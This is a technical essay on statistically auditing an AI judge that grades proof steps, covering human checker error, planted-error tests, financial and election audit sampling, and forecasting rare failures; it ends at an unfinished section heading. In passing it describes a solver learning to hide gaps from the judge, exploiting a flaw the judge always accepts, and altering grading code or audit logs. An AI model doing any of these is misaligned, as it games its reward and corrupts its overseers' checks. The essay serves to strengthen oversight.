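The three experts agreed on a flawed solution only if they all named the same first error, which partly explains the gap between the columns. The figures also leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly for lack of agreement. If those are included, the first three experts were unanimous on fewer than half of all solutions. The experts had passed an examination for the task, and the team gave them reference solutions because they hesitated when unsure of the right approach.

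Human checkers can agree that a solution is flawed but disagree about where it first goes wrong. In the TOME-Math audit, Fang and colleagues report that two annotators gave the same verdict on 89.4% of 180 solutions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. When both annotators rejected a solution, they chose the same first flawed step only 52.8% of the time, and their choices were within one step 76.9% of the time. These numbers come from the same table as the doubtful error rates discussed earlier, so they also need confirmation.

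In a step audit, disagreement about where the first error occurs can change the number of false acceptances. Suppose one checker places the first error at step 3, another places it at step 6, and the judge accepted steps 3 to 5. Under the strict rule for inherited errors, the judge made three false acceptances according to the first checker and none according to the second.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) estimates its human graders' error rate from how often they agreed. The 13 graders, all former competitors at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, marked over 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. For about a tenth of the proofs, two graders marked each one independently, and they agreed on 90.4%. If each grader errs independently with probability *e*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1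 − *e*)² + *e*², which gives an *e* of about 5%.

This calculation assumes that graders are as likely to reject a sound proof as to pass a flawed one, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that most inconsistencies came from errors that one grader had overlooked. If every disagreement came from an overlooked error, the same 90.4% agreement rate would imply that each grader missed about 9% of the flawed proofs, given that about 57% of the proofs in the corpus are incorrect.

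When flaws are rare, agreement is an even poorer guide to the catch rate. If 1% of steps are flawed, two checkers who each miss half of the flaws and wrongly flag 0.1% of sound steps would agree 99.3% of the time.

Errors can also survive several rounds of review. Annotators from a pool of 52 made the Hard2Verify labels and put them through three reviews before Pandit and colleagues released them. Nie and colleagues later re-examined all 200 solutions and changed five of the 42 labeled valid to invalid, and a human expert confirmed each change. They changed none from invalid to valid. Four of the five contained a false step, such as an appeal to a theorem that does not exist, and the fifth left out half of the required proof.

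One of the false steps was the claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square divided into one rectangle filling the top half and two squares side by side below it, because the cut between the two squares stops halfway up. The annotators had accepted the claim, and the rest of the proof depended on it.

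If the new labels are right, the original annotators missed only 3% of the invalid solutions (5 of 163), but 12% of the solutions they called valid were actually invalid. The first figure is their miss rate and the second is their false-acceptance share, the same two quantities that describe the judge.

### Disputed steps that leave the sample

Benchmark designers often discard items on which experts disagree, because they want labels they can trust. In an audit, discarding these items removes the hardest cases from the population, while the audit's claim still appears to cover them. Letting checkers skip difficult items has a similar effect. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders abstain when a proof was too complex or convoluted, which was reasonable for building a dataset.

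Suppose checkers would disagree about 5% of the accepted steps in the running example, and these 9,000 steps contain 1,080 of the 1,800 false acceptances. The other 171,000 steps contain 720, a false-acceptance share of 0.42%. An auditor who discards disputed steps keeps about 570 of 600 checks and can expect to find two or three flaws. In 31% of such audits, the nominal 95% upper bound falls below the true share of 1%, even if the checkers are always right about the steps that remain.

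The auditor can keep the guarantee by counting every unresolved step as flawed. In this example, that means about 32 flaws in 600 checks and an upper bound of around 7%. Sending the 30 disputed steps to a more expert reviewer costs far less than adding enough checks to compensate for the loose bound. If some steps remain undecidable, the auditor can report their share separately and limit the claim to the others.

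### Hiding the judge's verdict

A checker who knows that the judge accepted a step may read it less critically. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of risks in evaluation by language models, calls this a rubber-stamp effect, in which tired assessors gradually start approving the labels a model supplies. The catalogue proposes measuring the effect by comparing labels people made unaided with labels they made by verifying a model's output.

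If every sampled step comes from the accepted pile, the checkers will soon work out what the judge decided, even if the verdict is hidden. To avoid this, the auditor can mix in some rejected steps. Using 60 of the 600 checks for this would raise the standard error of the false-acceptance share by only about 5%, and would also provide some information about false rejections.

Hiding the verdict may deprive checkers of useful help. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing graders a list of possible problems in each proof, written by the model o4-mini without a final verdict. Graders said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To test for bias, the team compared how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but the comparison could have missed a small bias.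 The team withheld the lists in experiments that used a language model's judgments to select the proofs. An auditor can similarly have checkers record a verdict before they see the AI comments and another afterwards, and keep both.

### Reviewing flags, double-coding and adjudication

The easiest way to remove false alarms is to have a second reviewer check the flagged steps. In the running example, this means rechecking about 17 steps, of which about five are really flawed. If the second reviewer judges them all correctly, the false alarms disappear, but nobody rechecks the 583 steps that the first checker passed, so every correction lowers the judge's measured error rate.

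In discrepancy analysis, medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for use without a perfect reference, says that researchers typically advise against this because it produces biased estimates. Rechecking only the flags in an audit of accepted steps is the same method, because the flags are exactly the cases where the person and the judge disagree. If checkers catch only half of the flaws, a 95% upper bound based on confirmed flags alone will be too low in 20% of audits of the running example.

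The same gap exists when people review only what an AI system flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. That review could not show how many mistakes the checker had missed. The researchers measured this by inserting 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60% of them.

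Checking a random sample of unflagged items is another way to look for misses. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed all 29 proofs that an AI check had marked as wrong and overturned three verdicts. They also reviewed 18 of the 371 proofs that the check had classed as valid but different from the human proof. This second sample is the right kind but small. Even if all 18 classifications were correct, the upper bound on the share of wrong classifications among the 371 would be about 15%.

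In double-coding, two people grade the same step without seeing each other's verdict, and a third person adjudicates disagreements. If each checker independently catches 80% of flaws, at least one of them will flag 96%, and a reliable adjudicator can remove the false alarms. But their errors are probably not independent. Suppose 15% of flaws are too subtle for either checker, and each checker catches 94% of the rest. Each still catches 80% of all flaws, but together they flag only 85%.

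Double-coding every step also doubles the grading work in an audit, not counting adjudication. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proof grading, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, with two graders per problem where possible and a third for disagreements. Many audits therefore double-code only a random subset. A subset of 180 steps can teach an auditor a fair amount about false alarms, but it would contain only about two false acceptances, far too few to measure the catch rate.

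The auditor should also send low-confidence verdicts to the adjudicator, as Fang and colleagues do, because this catches some of the steps on which two unsure checkers happened to agree.

Using another language model as the adjudicator is cheaper, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 proofs on which the human grade contradicted three AI judges. Without knowing who had given which verdict, it agreed with the AI judges in 18 cases and with the human in 22. The paper does not treat the 18 cases as proven human errors, because a second model's disagreement with a human grade does not establish that the grade is wrong.

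### Planted errors as a test of the checkers

The auditor can measure the catch rate by planting steps known to be flawed among the sampled ones. The checkers should know that some steps are planted, but not which. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used this approach to study how well people find mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions, verified by hand that there was no other intended change, and asked participants to locate the error and name its type. Asking for the location is also useful in an audit, because it distinguishes checkers who found the error from those who guessed that there was one.

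Suppose the checkers catch 45 of 50 planted errors. The exact 95% lower bound on their catch rate is 80%. To use this in a guaranteed bound on the judge, the auditor has to split the 5% risk between two estimates, the catch rate and the rate of confirmed flaws. At 2.5% risk each, the lower bound on the catch rate is 78%. If a second review has confirmed five flaws in 600 steps, the upper bound on the rate of confirmed flaws is 1.93%. Dividing by 0.78 gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of all flaws, including those the checkers missed.

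The table compares the treatments for a typical audit of the running example.

| Treatment of checker errors | Flaws counted in 600 checks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers make no mistakes | 6 | 2.0% |
| Every flag counts as a flaw | 17 | 4.2% |
| Only confirmed flags count, misses ignored | 5 | 1.7% |
| Confirmed flags, catch rate known to be 80% | 5 | 2.2% |
| Confirmed flags, catch rate estimated from 50 planted errors | 5 | 2.5% |

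The 1.7% bound is the lowest in the table only because it leaves out the flaws that checkers missed. Using planted errors to account for these misses takes 50 extra checks and still gives a much tighter bound than counting every flag. The catch rate here is the chance that a checker flags a flaw and the second review confirms it, so the planted errors that checkers flag should go through the second review too.

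Planted errors may not resemble real ones, which is their main weakness for testing human checkers as well as AI judges. Pandit and colleagues kept them out of Hard2Verify for that reason. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in research papers and found that AI reviewers generally caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A test made of blatant errors would therefore overstate the catch rate for subtle ones. This matters in an audit of accepted steps, where the judge has already missed any flaws, so those flaws may well be subtle.

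Natural errors would be a better test, but most collections contain only errors that somebody has noticed. Solutions with a wrong final answer are an exception. If the judge accepted every step of such a solution, it must have accepted at least one wrong step, provided the reference answer is right and the solution states all its reasoning. The auditor can give these solutions to the checkers without the reference answer and count how often they find a flaw. This catch rate applies to flaws that change the answer, and checkers may find it harder to spot a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer.

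### When people and the judge miss the same flaws

Latent-class models estimate error rates without planted errors or a trusted label. They treat each step's true status as unknown and look for the rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. If three checkers have catch rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ and false-alarm rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the probability that the first two flag a step and the third passes it is

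*ps*₁*s*₂(1 − *s*₃) + (1 − *p*)*r*₁*r*₂(1 − *r*₃).

Three checkers can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent, just enough to solve for the seven unknown rates. Two checkers give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so an auditor would need further assumptions, such as Dekoninck and colleagues' single error rate.

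The formula multiplies the checkers' rates because it assumes conditional independence, meaning that once a step's true status is known, one checker's verdict doesn't help predict another's. This assumption fails if some flaws are harder for every checker to find. Suppose all three checkers catch the same half of the false acceptances in the running example and miss the rest. Their verdicts agree perfectly, so the model estimates a catch rate of 100% and a false-acceptance share of 0.5%, when the correct figures are 50% and 1%. The data can't reveal the mistake, because three checkers' verdicts give only seven independent frequencies and the model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns.

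Treating the judge as one of the checkers makes the assumption even riskier. Suppose a person catches 90% of the 19,800 flawed steps in the running example and misses 1,980. The table shows two ways those misses could be distributed.

| | Misses unrelated to the judge's | Misses partly shared with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed by both | 180 | 900 |
| Person's catch rate on the steps the judge accepted | 90% | 50% |
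| False-acceptance share that the audit would find | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Agreement between person and judge on flawed steps | 83% | 90% |

When the checker tends to miss the same errors as the judge, the audit finds only half of the false acceptances, yet the two agree more often. High agreement can therefore occur with a good judge or with a checker who shares the judge's blind spots. A general test of the checker would not reveal the problem, because the overall catch rate is 90% in both columns.

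Some evidence suggests that people and language models share blind spots. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested both on chains of reasoning altered by adding contradictions, inventing facts or leaving out steps, and both found omissions hardest to detect. The paper's explanation is that a reader can point to a contradiction, whereas an omission requires noticing what is absent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers struggled with omissions, and seven of its 100 planted errors were missed by every system.

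In under 1% of ProcessBench cases, mostly Olympiad-level problems, Zheng and colleagues found that the experts had agreed that a solution was fully correct even though its final answer was wrong. The team discarded these cases, but they would be among the most valuable to an auditor, because the answer key reveals an error that the experts all missed.

More specific instructions may reduce the shared misses. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Human checkers could use a similar list, for example by noting the conditions a theorem requires before checking whether the step establishes them. However, the prompts were tested only on models.

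Evidence from a different source helps more than a second reader with the same habits. The auditor might test a formula numerically, look for a counterexample or translate a small sample of steps into a formal proof language. Shared tools make the check less independent. Hard2Verify's annotators could use language models as aids, and a checker who consults a model similar to the judge may well make the same mistakes as the judge.

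### When the question is endorsement

All these remedies assume that each step has a correct label that a careful enough checker could find. This is reasonable when the checker is judging whether a step is correct, but less so when the checker is deciding whether to endorse the way of reasoning. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, compared 144 pairs of human judgments on 43 questions. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight.

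Some apparent errors reflect differences in the grading standard or the answer format. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, some disputes were about whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proof. Of the 45 proofs that the AI judges passed and people failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5 out of 7. The AI judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they could not record that a proof was largely right but had a gap (the paper calls this a scale artifact).

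If two reasonable checkers endorse different ways of reasoning, there is no catch rate to estimate, and an adjudicator can only add a third opinion. The audit can still estimate how often checkers of a given kind would decline to endorse an accepted step, but it must then sample checkers as well as steps. Suppose the average checker would decline 5% of steps, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between checkers. If three checkers divide 600 steps, differences between checkers add a standard error of 1.7 points, about twice the 0.9 points from sampling the steps. Having the three checkers review more steps would not reduce the checker error, but dividing the same 600 steps among twelve checkers would halve it to 0.9 points.

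## Rare grading failures with large consequences

Human checkers, however accurate, can find flaws only in the steps they are sent. This limit matters little when flaws are fairly common and equally harmful, since the sampled flaws represent the rest, but much more when a few false acceptances could cause most of the harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now use language models so heavily that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. The same is true of an AI judge that grades millions of steps.

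### What a random audit can miss

Under the zero-error rule, showing with 95% confidence that a failure affects at most 1 in 10,000 accepted steps takes 29,956 checks with no failures found, about 50 times the 600 available in the running example. For 1 in 100,000, Kaur gives 299,572. If the claim covers only the 180,000 accepted steps in the batch, the 1 in 10,000 bound takes about 27,600 checks, still 15% of those steps.

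The same limit applies when the auditor starts by choosing an audit rate *f*, because the chance of missing all *D* failures in a batch is then about (1 − *f*)ᴰ.

| Audit rate | Chance of seeing at least one of ten failures | Failures needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 3.3% | 898 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

At a 1% audit rate, there is about a 90% chance that checkers see none of ten failures. If checkers catch only 80% of the flaws they are shown, the effective rate falls to 0.8%, and 373 failures must occur before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95%.

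Kaur also calculates how far a clean sample should change someone's opinion. If the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or half that, and both seem equally likely at first, 520 clean trials lower the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%. A single failure in 520 trials would nearly double them. If trusting a bad system is 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, the system is worth trusting only once those odds fall to 1 to 100. That takes 92,097 clean trials at these rates, but only 915 if the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%.

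### Adding up losses instead of errors

An auditor who cares about harm can give each accepted step a loss ℓᵢ, the cost of accepting it if it is flawed. With inverse-probability weights, the estimated total loss is

Σ ξᵢ*y*ᵢℓᵢ/πᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a flawed step, ξᵢ is 1 for a checked one and πᵢ is the audit probability. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is Σ *y*ᵢℓᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1), so a flaw that costs 1,000 times as much adds a million times as much variance.

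Suppose 2,000 of the accepted steps in the running example support something important, and a flaw in any of them would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A flaw in any of the other 178,000 would cause a loss of 1 unit. If ten of the 1,800 false acceptances are among the important steps, the total loss is 10 × 1,000 + 1,790 = 11,790 units, and those ten steps account for 85% of it.

A uniform sample of 600 misses all ten rare failures about 97% of the time, and the estimated loss is then around 1,800 units. If the sample includes one of the ten, that step alone adds 300,000 units to the estimate. The standard error is about 54,700 units, nearly five times the true loss.

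The upper bound on the loss is even worse. Suppose the auditor finds six errors in 600 checks and knows only that no flaw can cause a loss of more than 1,000 units. The auditor must then allow for about 3,500 false acceptances and a loss of 3.5 million units. If the sample has no errors, the bound is still about 900,000 units, all of it from unchecked steps. Knowing which steps are important helps only a little if the sample stays uniform, because about seven of the 600 checks will fall on them. If those seven checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for important steps is still 35%, or a loss of about 700,000 units.

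### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors faced this problem in the 1950s. Most entries in a company's accounts are correct, and a few large ones can make up most of the money. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey from the US National Academies, describes how Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells looked for a method that would still work when a sample contained no errors. The usual normal approximation gave poor upper bounds. In simulations the survey reports, 1% of entries were overstated and each sample had 800 entries. The true total error exceeded the upper limit of a nominal 95% interval 14.4% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%.

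Stringer's solution, developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, became monetary-unit sampling. The auditor samples dollars instead of entries and checks the entry each chosen dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be checked as one for $100. For each checked entry, the auditor records the taint, which is the error as a fraction of the recorded amount.

In a step audit, stakes take the place of dollars. Let *S* be the sum of all the stakes ℓᵢ, and let each draw pick step *i* with probability ℓᵢ/*S*. If the actual loss from step *i* is *x*ᵢ, its taint is *x*ᵢ/ℓᵢ, and the average taint over many draws is

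Σ (ℓᵢ/*S*)(*x*ᵢ/ℓᵢ) = Σ *x*ᵢ/*S*.

The average taint is the total loss divided by the total stakes, *S*. Since *S* is known, multiplying any upper bound on the average taint by *S* gives an upper bound on the total loss, as the teaching notes *Dollar-unit sampling and "taint"* explain.

The stakes in the example add up to 2,178,000 units. Of 600 draws, about 551 fall on the important steps, and a typical audit finds three flaws. If each flaw results in the loss of its full stake, the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.29% gives an upper bound on the loss of about 28,000 units, compared with 3.5 million from the uniform sample. The standard error falls from 54,700 to about 6,500.

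Sometimes a flaw costs less than its full stake, for example because a later step repairs part of the damage. The Stringer bound takes account of this. Let *P*(*j*) be the upper bound on the error rate after *j* errors, and put the taints in order from the largest, *t*₁, to the smallest, *t*ₘ. The bound on the loss is

*S* × [*P*(0) + Σ (*P*(*j*) − *P*(*j* − 1)) *t*ⱼ], with the sum running from *j* = 1 to *m*.

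With taints of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the bound in the example drops from 28,000 to about 21,000 units. According to the survey, nobody had proved that this formula always reaches its stated confidence. Simulations suggested that it does, and that the bound is often higher than necessary. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga also consider the bound too conservative and propose a tighter one based on weighted empirical likelihood.

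The method requires knowing the largest loss each item could cause. An overstated invoice can't be wrong by more than its recorded amount, but a reasoning step has no recorded amount, so the developer has to set its stake from the intended use of the grade. If the developer mistakenly gave a stake of 1 to the ten steps that could cause large losses, each would have only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of entering the sample, far less than under uniform sampling. The bound would also fail, because the losses from those steps would exceed their stakes. Audits have a similar gap, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company audits, warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal items left out of the accounts.

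The standard also suggests individually examining, rather than sampling, any item whose possible misstatement could alone reach the tolerable total. Under this guidance, if the developer in the example can tolerate a loss of only 500 units, people should check all 2,000 important steps. With only 600 checks, the developer would have to keep at least 1,400 of those steps out of use.

### Discovery sampling

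Discovery sampling is used in audits where the expected number of defects is zero and finding even one calls for action. Statistically, it is an acceptance plan that allows no errors, applied to a serious kind of defect. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes it as starting from an assumption of innocence. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devoted a volume of its sampling guide to the method, *Discovery Sampling* (1968).

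The auditor chooses a sample large enough that, if the batch contains a given number of failures, it will probably catch at least one. If ten of the 2,000 important steps are flawed, checking about 517 of the 2,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed step. The sample is meant to find failures rather than measure the error rate precisely, so the auditor's response to a discovery matters more than the estimate. The PCAOB tells financial auditors that fraud ordinarily requires them to consider wider implications than an honest error does. Similarly, if checkers find that a solver has learned to hide a gap from the judge, the auditor should look for the same trick throughout the batch instead of just adding one to the error count.

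### Limiting the chance of a wrong decision

A risk-limiting audit helps election officials check whether the reported winner really won, which a few miscounted ballots usually don't change. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines it as an audit that leads to a correction with probability at least 1 − α if the reported outcome is wrong, and never calls for changing a correct outcome. The risk limit α might be 5%, as in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018).

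The audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported winner lost, and officials examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that only the full count can overturn the result, because changing it based on a sample could replace a correct result with a wrong one. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), the chance of certifying the wrong winner in a two-candidate race is usually highest when the true result is a tie, so the auditor sets the evidence threshold for that case.

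A risk-limiting design could determine whether to use a batch of step grades. It would start from the hypothesis that the batch's total loss is above an agreed limit, and people would check steps until they could reject that hypothesis or had regraded the whole batch. An ordinary acceptance plan also limits the chance of using a bad batch, but it permanently rejects some good ones. Under a risk-limiting design, a good batch always passes eventually, although it may need a full regrade. This guarantee assumes that the human regrades are correct.

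This design saves work when the margin is wide. An election audit may need to check nearly every ballot in a close race but only a few in a landslide. If a batch passes only when no important step is flawed, the margin is as narrow as possible, because one flawed step changes the result. A random sample of *n* of the 2,000 important steps misses a lone flaw with probability 1 − *n*/2,000, so a 5% risk limit requires 1,900 checks.

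### When a good average is enough

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* makes an argument about training AI systems that resembles Dodge and Romig's defence of average quality limits. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

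When the inputs change, such a system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ*k*√*T*.

The average loss per decision is proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a mistake, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The average shrinks as *T* grows, but if ρ becomes 1,000 times as large, it takes a million times as many decisions to bring the average back to the same level. The limit is meaningless when one decision can destroy most of the value at stake.

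The proof behind this limit covers convex loss functions, which neural networks don't have, so Christiano offers it as a heuristic for them. The proof also assumes a perfect objective. In step grading, the judge's verdicts are the objective, so a false acceptance is an error in the objective, and more training on the same verdicts will not remove it. The argument therefore supports relying on an average only if people keep finding and correcting the judge's mistakes.

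### Which false acceptances average out in training

Scattered grading mistakes should do little harm. The judge in the running example accepts 98.9% of sound steps and 9.1% of flawed ones. If the 9.1% applies equally to every kind of flaw, a solver rewarded for accepted steps still does far better by writing sound ones. An overlooked sign error adds some noise to the training signal, but the solver can't learn a trick from it.

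A flaw that the judge always accepts, by contrast, could become more common through training, even if it is very rare at first. Suppose 20 of the 1,800 false acceptances consist of dividing by an expression without checking that it isn't zero, and the judge accepts every such step. The flawed version then earns reward 100% of the time, slightly more often than a sound step, and saves the solver some work. If the number of these steps doubled in each new batch of the same size, an audit of 600 accepted steps per batch would have a 6.5% chance of including one in the first batch. The chance of having found at least one would not pass 95% until the sixth batch. By then, 1,260 such steps would have earned reward.

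This problem may still be low-stakes if the solver is only an experiment, because the developer can fix the judge, regrade the old batches and train again. It is no longer low-stakes if the solver goes into use before anyone notices the problem, or if other models have already learned from the solver's output.

Some false acceptances cause harm even when no model is trained on them. If engineers rely on an accepted proof that a control program is safe, one false step can cause an accident, even if the other 179,999 grades are correct. In a training set, the same step would add only trivial noise. The potential harm depends on how people use the grade, not on the mathematics. It also grows with reuse, as when a developer copies a flawed solution into thousands of training examples.

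Errors that damage the process for correcting errors also don't average out. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training process. If the judge accepts a step in which the solver alters the grading code or the audit log, later checks may no longer measure the judge's accuracy.

Christiano adds that a world of low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous, because things can get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. In a step audit, flaws that both people and the judge miss could build up in this way.

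### Searching for failures

An auditor who can't make 29,956 random checks may look for failures directly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test questions for another, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of harmful replies. A similar search could ask a model to write flawed steps that the judge accepts. Each success gives the developer something to fix, but the number of successes doesn't measure how often the solver makes such mistakes by itself.

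Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimised search can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution.

Treating a failed search as reassuring requires an assumption about how good the search is. Kaur counts all the attempts in an adaptive search as one trial because each attempt builds on the one before. Suppose such a search finds a serious failure in 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is bad fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much if bad systems fail 1 time in 1,000 and acceptable ones 1 time in 2,000. If the search also finds a serious failure in 85% of acceptable systems, a failed search lowers the odds only by a factor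 of 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the search's success rate against bad systems by running it on a system known to have the problem, but admits that its success rate against acceptable systems is harder to estimate.

With importance sampling, a search for rare failures can also estimate how often they occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

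Counting rare answers raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully in tests. Its single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the 313 requests, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples per request.

A developer could similarly steer a solver towards steps that fool the judge and have people check them. The altered solver must be able to produce every kind of failure the original can, which Angell and colleagues ensure by mixing in the original model. Even then, a failure the altered solver rarely produces will usually not appear in 500 samples, and would get a very large weight if it did. The estimate is right on average, but it does not provide a guaranteed upper bound.

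### Planting flaws to test the judge

Planted flaws can test the judge on mistakes that a random sample would almost never contain. The developer inserts a known error into each of a set of sound steps and counts how many of the altered steps the judge accepts. Since the developer knows the right verdicts, people only need to confirm that each insertion created an error. If the judge rejects all of 2,995 planted flaws of one serious kind, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such flaws is 0.1%.

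To estimate how many flaws the judge has accepted, the auditor also needs the number it rejected. Suppose people confirm that the judge has caught 1,000 natural flaws of the same kind. It would have accepted about one more if it missed 0.1% of such flaws, and about 111 more if it missed 10%.

Like the tests of human checkers, this calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to catch as natural ones. That becomes less plausible as training continues, because rewards from the judge encourage the solver to drop the flaws the judge catches and keep those it accepts. The natural flaws may therefore become harder to catch while the planted ones stay the same.

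### Estimating what two searches missed

An auditor can estimate how many false acceptances remain undetected by comparing two searches for them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose the first search finds 40 false acceptances, the second finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 30% of those known from the first. If it also found 30% of all false acceptances, there are 100 in total. The two searches found 58 different ones, so both missed the other 42.

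This estimate, like those from latent-class models, can be far too low if some flaws are harder for everyone to find. If the batch also contained 300 subtle flaws that neither search could detect, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate 100.

After many searches, a capture–recapture estimator that Anne Chao published in 1984 can estimate how many flaws have not yet been found. If *f*₁ flaws were found exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimate is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). For example, if 30 flaws have turned up once and 15 twice, at least 30 more probably remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach and notes that it errs on the low side and covers only what the same sampling process could still draw. An auditor needs an upper limit on unseen failures, and this estimate is closer to a lower limit, though a high estimate is still a useful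 warning.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A judge that rejects a flawed step on one run might accept it on another. The probability of acceptance over repeated runs shows how close the judge comes to failing, even when no failure has occurred. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast the worst case in a much larger set of inputs.

The method estimates the probability *p* that each test input produces the unwanted behaviour and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score often falls along a straight line. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the share of inputs above even higher scores.

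Suppose a developer runs a judge many times on each of 1,000 steps known to be flawed. The fitted line shows that 1 in 100 of these steps has at least a 1% chance of acceptance, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, −ln *p* falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln *p* by 0.65 again. This gives a forecast of a 14% chance of acceptance for the worst step in 10,000 and a 28% chance for the worst in 100,000.

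Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecast of the worst case was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. They consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because underestimates give developers false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

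The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test inputs include the kinds that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large errors when these assumptions failed. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one of the worse cases.

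The second assumption could easily fail. Suppose 1 in 50,000 flawed steps uses a trick that the judge always accepts. A test set of 1,000 flawed steps would have a 98% chance of containing no such step. The forecast for the worst step in 100,000 would then stay near 28%, although the true figure is probably 100%.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning models so that their highest risk scores lay closer to the fitted line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Developers might train a judge this way, but they would need many training examples of the rare flaws. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

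## Repeated looks at the data and graders under changing conditions

The bounds so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance and that the judge, the solver and the problems stay the same. Real audits often break both assumptions. Human verdicts arrive one at a time, so an auditor can watch the bound and stop when it looks good. Developers also replace judges, and training changes solvers.

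### Stopping when the result looks good

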